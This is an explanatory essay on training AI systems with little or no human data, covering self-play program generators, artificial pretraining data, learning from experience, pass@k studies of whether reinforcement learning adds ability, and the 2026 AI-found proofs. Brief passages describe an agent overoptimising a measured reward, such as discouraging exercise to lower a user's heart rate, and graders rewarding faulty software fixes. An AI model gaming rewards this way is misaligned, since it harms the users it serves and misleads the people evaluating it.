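### Learning from the output of programs

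The system trains two networks together, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short computer programs, each of which outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner predicts each next byte in the sequence, as a language model predicts the next token. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple machine that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in principle the generator can produce any pattern that a computer can.

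The machine's memory is a row of cells that each hold one byte. In the program +[.++], the first plus sign raises a cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat the instructions inside them until the cell is 0. The dot outputs the cell's value, and the two plus signs add 2 to it, so the program outputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After 255 the cell wraps round to 1, so the loop never ends by itself. The system stops it when the sequence is long enough. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error.

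Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system replaces some of them with slightly edited versions of earlier successes, and also reruns some old programs so that the learner doesn't forget them.
2. The machine runs the programs.
3. The learner trains on the output by ordinary next-byte prediction.
4. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each program.

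The reward is

reward = |Σ P · g · (θ_past − θ_now)|

θ_now is a parameter of the learner, and θ_past is the value it had halfway through the training so far. g is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss on this sequence would rise if that parameter increased. P is a weight for each parameter, and the sum covers all of them. It estimates how much the learner's recent changes have reduced its loss on the sequence.

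Suppose the learner has two parameters, both with a weight of 1. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 0.5 and the second has fallen by 0.2. If the gradients for a sequence are −2 and 1, the reward is (−2)(−0.5) + (1)(0.2) = 1.2. For a sequence the learner has mastered, the gradients are close to zero, so the reward is too. For random bytes, the gradients have no consistent relation to how the parameters have changed, so the terms tend to cancel. The generator therefore gets the most reward for sequences the learner is partway through learning, much as other proposers get the most for problems the solver sometimes gets right.

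### Results on data the learner never saw

The models had fewer than 25 million parameters and trained on up to 34 billion bytes. If the largest model trained on all 34 billion, its training took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is half as much as Patel and Han's largest small-model run, though the estimate excludes the generator's compute.

Cowsik and colleagues then measured the learner's loss on natural data without training it further. The table gives the results for models with 1 million parameters, in bits per byte. A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score 8.

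| Test data | Trained on random programs | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Formal mathematics | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Recorded speech | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play taught the learner something that carried over to text, but 5.34 bits is still a very poor score. A predictor that used only the frequency of each character in English prose would score about 4.5, and large models trained on text score below 1. The learner starts every passage with no information about letters, so it has to learn even these frequencies from the passage itself.

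For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so the generator could no longer learn which ones had helped. On text, this version still achieved about three-quarters of self-play's improvement over random programs, so other parts of the procedure must matter a good deal. One may be the archive of programs to edit, which deliberately keeps a variety of lengths and loop depths. On images, most of the gain depended on rewarding the right programs.

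The loss also fell predictably as training computation, C, increased, following E + A/C^s. On text, s was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above the floor, E. Published exponents for models trained on text are between 0.048 and 0.099, which correspond to removing 10% to 20%. The steeper slope doesn't make self-play the better method, because its floor is higher and the model still has easy things left to learn. Easy gains can matter a lot, as in the DNA test, where the exponent was 0.435, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for models trained on DNA. The DNA data uses only eight of the 256 possible values, and learning that alone cuts the loss from 8 bits to 3.

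Cowsik and colleagues trained a 24.4-million-parameter model on natural data, starting either from random parameters or from the parameters it had at the end of self-play. Starting from self-play cut the training needed from 496 million to 320 million tokens for environmental sounds, and from 588 million to 421 million for images. It also helped with text, but the gaps in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. They don't compare self-play with training on text at equal computation, and this experiment is the closest they come.

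These savings don't count the training done in self-play. If the starting model came from the longest run, it had trained on 34 billion bytes to save about 170 million, so a developer would have to reuse it around 200 times to break even. Cowsik and colleagues do point out that one such model can be the starting point for many others.

"Zero data" also describes only the training. The researchers used the loss on text and DNA to choose settings, and they added ten instructions for operations common in human-written programs.

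### Patterns without facts

The learner also became capable of in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. In an addition task, for example, it might see 7, 5, 12, then 20, 4, 24, then 9, 30, and have to continue with 39. After about four examples, it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right too. It was almost perfect at reversing strings and at looking up pairs it had seen earlier. Models trained on random programs showed little in-context learning. Models trained on random grammars did well at looking up pairs but poorly at most other tasks, although they predicted text and code better than the self-play learner did.

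To explain their results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + C/D_u^g

In this formula, C is a constant, D_c is contingent information (facts about a particular world), and D_u is universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and counting, which appears in many kinds of data. Self-play increases only D_u, so the penalty for missing facts stays the same however long training runs. The formula can't be exact, because it would give a model with no facts an infinite penalty, but the distinction between facts and structure is useful.

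Suppose a passage mentions a Dr Quispe from Arequipa twice. A model trained only on programs can complete the name the second time by copying it, but it can't predict the name the first time. It also has no way to learn that Arequipa is a city in Peru or that people carry umbrellas because of rain. Searching through more programs would not help. Some program prints a true history of Peru, but others print false ones, and nothing in the computation shows which one is true.

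A model could learn some of this from a very long input. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model only on artificial languages, with a new one for every sequence, so the model has to infer each language from the tokens it has read so far. Such a model might need less text to learn English, but it would still need some English text.

### Artificial sequences as a warm-up

In earlier work on artificial data, the generator did not adapt to the learner. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters. The resulting sequences are partly predictable. For example, a character that is common at the start is usually common at the end. Models trained on these sequences predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. Bloem describes the method as trading computation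 for data.

Most researchers train models on artificial sequences only briefly, before ordinary pretraining on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, a rule chosen to resemble the way clauses nest in human language. They count the steps spent on brackets as part of the total, so if 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text match the results of 10,000 steps on text alone, training takes 35% fewer steps.

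Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters could reach the same loss with less data if they first trained on a little abstract data, amounting to 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. They needed 55% of the usual data for text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on grids of coloured cells before training them on text. The cells change according to the colours around them. Each sequence of grids follows its own randomly chosen rule, so the model has to infer the rule to predict the next grid. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of these sequences lowered the perplexity of models with up to 3 billion parameters by about 4% to 9%. The 3-billion-parameter model, which trained on 98 billion tokens of text, reached the final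 loss of a model without the warm-up 1.6 times as fast. The warm-up also worked better than one on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text.

The benefit came mainly from the attention layers, which let a model use earlier parts of its input. After the warm-up, 22 times as many components in these layers could find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, which helps a model copy what came next. Gains on reasoning tests were small. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

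Later evidence is less favourable where text is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating the available text works better than training on any of the artificial collections it tested, and that models gradually lose what they learned from artificial data once training on text begins. Lee and colleagues used their text only once, so their results apply to developers who still have fresh text. The two findings are compatible, but the later one matters more if text runs out. Its criticism is limited to training on artificial data before text.

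People also choose the rules, often guided by natural data. Lee and colleagues found that simpler automata worked best for code and more complex ones for web text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) automates the choice by selecting programs according to how well a network trained on their output later performs.

### More text from the same text

Developers can also keep the human text and generate more from it. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, develops ways to do this, including one for teaching a model the contents of a small specialised collection. In another, a model improves its own pretraining without learning from a stronger one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, describe that method in three steps:

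1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and computer code that implements its idea.
2. Train a model, already pretrained on the collection, to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Use it to write new documents based on the whole collection, and pretrain a model from scratch on the old and new documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between them. The generated documents were usually new text built around an idea from the original document.

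The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, using as little as a twentieth as much distinct text. With the same computation, their method consistently beat repeating the text 20 times. That baseline is strong, since Muennighoff and colleagues' formula estimates that 20 passes over a text help about as much as one pass over 12 times as much fresh text. The method also closed a significant part of the gap to a model with access to up to 20 times as much distinct text.

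This is a more practical response to a shortage than random programs, but all its reliable facts still come from people. The model can combine what two documents contain, but it cannot check any detail it adds that neither document supports.

### Learning from experience instead

An agent that acts in the world can collect facts that no document contains. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for agents that would act over months or years and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores.

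They argue that imitation limits a model to what people already understand. A model trained on the writing of an earlier century would have reasoned with that century's physics, and experiments could have corrected it but more of the same writing would not have. They also argue that training data has to improve along with the learner, because a capable agent soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data. The results of Cowsik and colleagues fit the second point, since a generator that adapted to the learner was far more useful than a fixed source of random programs.

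Another of Sutton's arguments counts against synthetic data even if the generator adapts. In *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024), Javed and Sutton argue that the world is many orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so an agent can't learn everything in advance and has to keep learning as it acts. By that reasoning, an agent that masters the small world of a simulator will still be unprepared for much of the real one.

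Experience overcomes the main limit of pure computation by supplying facts about the world. For example, an agent with a rain gauge in Lima can measure how much it rained there. But learning from experience is slow, because a fitness plan, unlike a simulated game, takes weeks to show results. An agent can also overoptimize a measured reward, for example by discouraging exercise to lower a user's heart rate. An agent that has to talk to people must still learn their language from them, and existing text is by far the easiest source to learn it from.

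Silver is now pursuing this approach at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment ever, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners".

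These articles cover the company's money, staff and computers, but no research results. The published evidence for Silver's approach comes mainly from his earlier work at DeepMind, and only some of that work, such as AlphaZero, used no human data. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Silver built with three of his new cofounders, began by imitating recordings of human players, and AlphaProof also started from human material.

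## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what text taught

AlphaProof and nearly all the self-play systems for language models start from human text, so part of what they can do after reinforcement learning must come from that text. The sceptic of 2023 thought all of it did. To test this, researchers ask whether a trained model solves problems it could not have solved before in any feasible number of attempts, or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The limit on attempts matters because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof.

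### The pass@k test

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k score is the average of this chance over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

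| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores more than four times as high as the base model. With 11 or more attempts, the base model scores higher because it still sometimes solves the second problem.

A high score at large k can also come from luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore have to read the reasoning, or use tasks such as programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

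### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was much the same in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In the researchers' own training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

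Luck explains little of the base model's lead. Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Loss of variety explains only part of the lead, because the trained model still fell behind when the researchers made its sampling more random to match the base model's variety.

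They also tested a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. It scored well above the base model at every k, so training on new text had widened the range of problems the model could solve, which training with rewards had not done.

These findings fit the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, in which a reward multiplies probabilities that the model already had. But the training runs were fairly short and the models small, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model surpass its base. Pass@k also counts correct answers from the base model that a user might never find. Without a verifier, nobody can pick the one right answer out of 256, and reliability on the first attempt matters most.

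### Longer training and rarer successes

ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, tried longer training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The training used a mix of reasoning tasks, a KL penalty, occasional policy resets and entropy controls. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

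Later work suggests that the result depends on how well the base model already does the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and then gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model solved fewer of the 2024 AIME problems than its base model did. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

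Reinforcement learning can produce a gain like the one on BoxNet without teaching the model a new strategy. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the same solution a hundred times as common, that chance rises above 99.9%. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

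They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. However, 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

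Researchers can study this question more closely in chess, where a position has few enough legal moves that they can calculate the probability a model gives each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A move with a 1% probability has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, so many of the newly favored correct moves would count as already reachable in the pass@k test.

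The chess models also gained more from reinforcement learning, and improved faster, if they had pretrained on more tokens. Pretraining loss predicted the puzzle score after reinforcement learning very closely, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mostly mathematical text. In these experiments, reinforcement learning worked better after pretraining on more text and did not make up for a lack of it.

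### Combining skills and reaching unsolved problems

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still never combine them. In a 2025 experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, without showing it f(g(x)), and the model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems brought no improvement unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two.

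Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile such results. In Qu's account, improvement depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training. In tests on three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve because they never put a whole solution together. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

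Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied a similar remedy to competition mathematics. They sampled each problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve. A teacher wrote structured solutions to 20 of these, and the model trained on them before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models' across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added very little outside text, but they may not explain the whole gain, because Cai and colleagues also changed which problems the models practised on.

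Practice on easier problems can have the same effect without a teacher. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 60%, it solves the long one about once in 165 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Together the stages can give the model an ability it effectively lacked at the start, even though each stage only strengthens something it could already do.

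Access to tools may also let reinforcement learning widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended what a search agent could solve when each search depended on the result of the one before, while training the agent to imitate expert searches on the same data reduced what it could solve. Reinforcement learning made no difference on pure reasoning. The experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters and only 200 training problems.

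### Self-play in the same test

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied the pass@k test to Absolute Zero, the system in which a model writes and solves its own programming tasks. They compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions with their base models on two programming benchmarks and the AIME. The self-play models did better when k was small. The base models did better when k was large, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the results show neither a clear loss of ability from self-play nor any expansion.

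Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play cannot give any probability to a solution that the base model could never produce. This is a weak limit in practice, because a language model gives almost every solution some probability, but a solution must still be common enough to find. They also report that the proposer's tasks got harder over time, while the model's output became less varied. Rewarding the proposer for a 50% solve rate, as R-Zero does, lowered the final accuracy by 2%.

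Self-Guided Self-Play is better evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability, because it solved almost 10% of the problems that its reinforcement learning baseline never solved. But that baseline was also a trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what the starting model could have solved with as many attempts.

### What more computation buys

Developers have quickly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later used for self-play, which has a starting score, a midpoint, a steepness and a ceiling. With a steepness of 2, close to what they report for their best recipe, training achieves half of the possible gain at the midpoint, 90% with three times that computation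 and 99% with ten times.

In their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results from the next 50,000 followed it closely. The score was the average success rate on held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. In a comparison of recipes, the best one, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61%, with a margin of about 2 points.

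That ceiling depends on more than what the model learned from text. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. The ceiling is also a limit on average success, so a model could approach it without learning to solve any problem that its base model could never solve.

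Later work makes the ceilings look less certain. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their runs, one with a ceiling and one in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount forever. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run that included programming levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Shen and colleagues point out that a ceiling becomes visible only after very long training, and most of their own runs were too short to show one.

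In the chess experiments with a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pretrained model, did not help because the extra practice could not make up for the poorer start.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The experiments so far used small models and problems with known answers. In autumn 2026, much stronger models solved problems that nobody had solved before.

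The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that Lean could check.

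In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI announced a faster method on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model discovered the proof in Anthropic's paper, which was also formalised in Lean. The advance is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

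No training text contained these proofs, so models can now go beyond the text they learned from. But the proofs don't show which stage of training made this possible. OpenAI's account says that the model had been training since August 28 but names no training method. Anthropic's abstract credits the model without describing its training. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* says that AI companies in general refine their models with reinforcement learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team described using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, instead of formal proof tools, for an earlier model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of this is evidence that self-play produced the proofs.

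People also contributed to the search. OpenAI's researchers chose the versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, and passed useful ideas between groups. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up a method that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, while OpenAI says it solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. OpenAI denies seeing the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

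To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to test the pretrained version of the same model on the same problem, with the same tools and number of agents. Neither account reports such a test. Pass@k would be an imperfect measure here because it assumes independent attempts, and these agents built on one another's results.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing strategies more common, then pretraining had already put the solution to a 90-year-old problem within reach of a large search. So even if the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, there may still be a lot of room for improvement in mathematics, where Lean can pick out a valid proof.

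### Work without a verifier

A computer can check proofs and programs, but correctness is less clear in creative work and ethical questions, as TechSpot notes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This growing gap suggests that skill does not carry over easily from one to the other.

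Direct measurements of transfer between subjects have given mixed results. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Even among tasks with definite answers, gains in the training subject did not reliably predict gains in others.

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, expects AI to overcome this. As Transformer describes his view, a system that has learned law, games and drug discovery from digital environments will probably have found an efficient way of learning in general. It could then pick up physical work from a few real examples. Such efficiency is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson also expects the market economy to solve any remaining shortage of data.

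Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the necessary data often doesn't exist. He thinks that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that text about a task usually doesn't record someone doing it. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For most other jobs, he compares training on text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help without relevant examples.

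Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap for two reasons. First, an isolated AI couldn't tell whether it was really improving. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, so even in a subject with good tests, training can reward the wrong thing. Second, some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, doesn't exist until people act.

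The second reason is stronger than the first, because better graders might fix a faulty test, but no amount of computation can reveal a choice that nobody has made. The second reason applies less to tasks such as designing an experiment or repairing a machine, where the outcome depends on physical laws that a simulator can partly reproduce. Reed's claim that abilities stay close to what a model has practised is also open to doubt, because SPIRAL's small models improved at mathematics by playing poker, although part of that gain may have come from learning to follow instructions.

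Neither man thinks AI can do without any real examples, so they differ mainly over how many it needs and how long they take to collect. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of data would take months and probably wouldn't be enough. Transformer also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on the road.

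A developer could test Davidson's view by training successive models only on synthetic and checkable tasks, then counting how many real examples each one needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If that number fell steeply from one model to the next, it would support his view. Reed would object that the test itself requires real jobs, but measuring a skill takes far fewer examples than teaching it.
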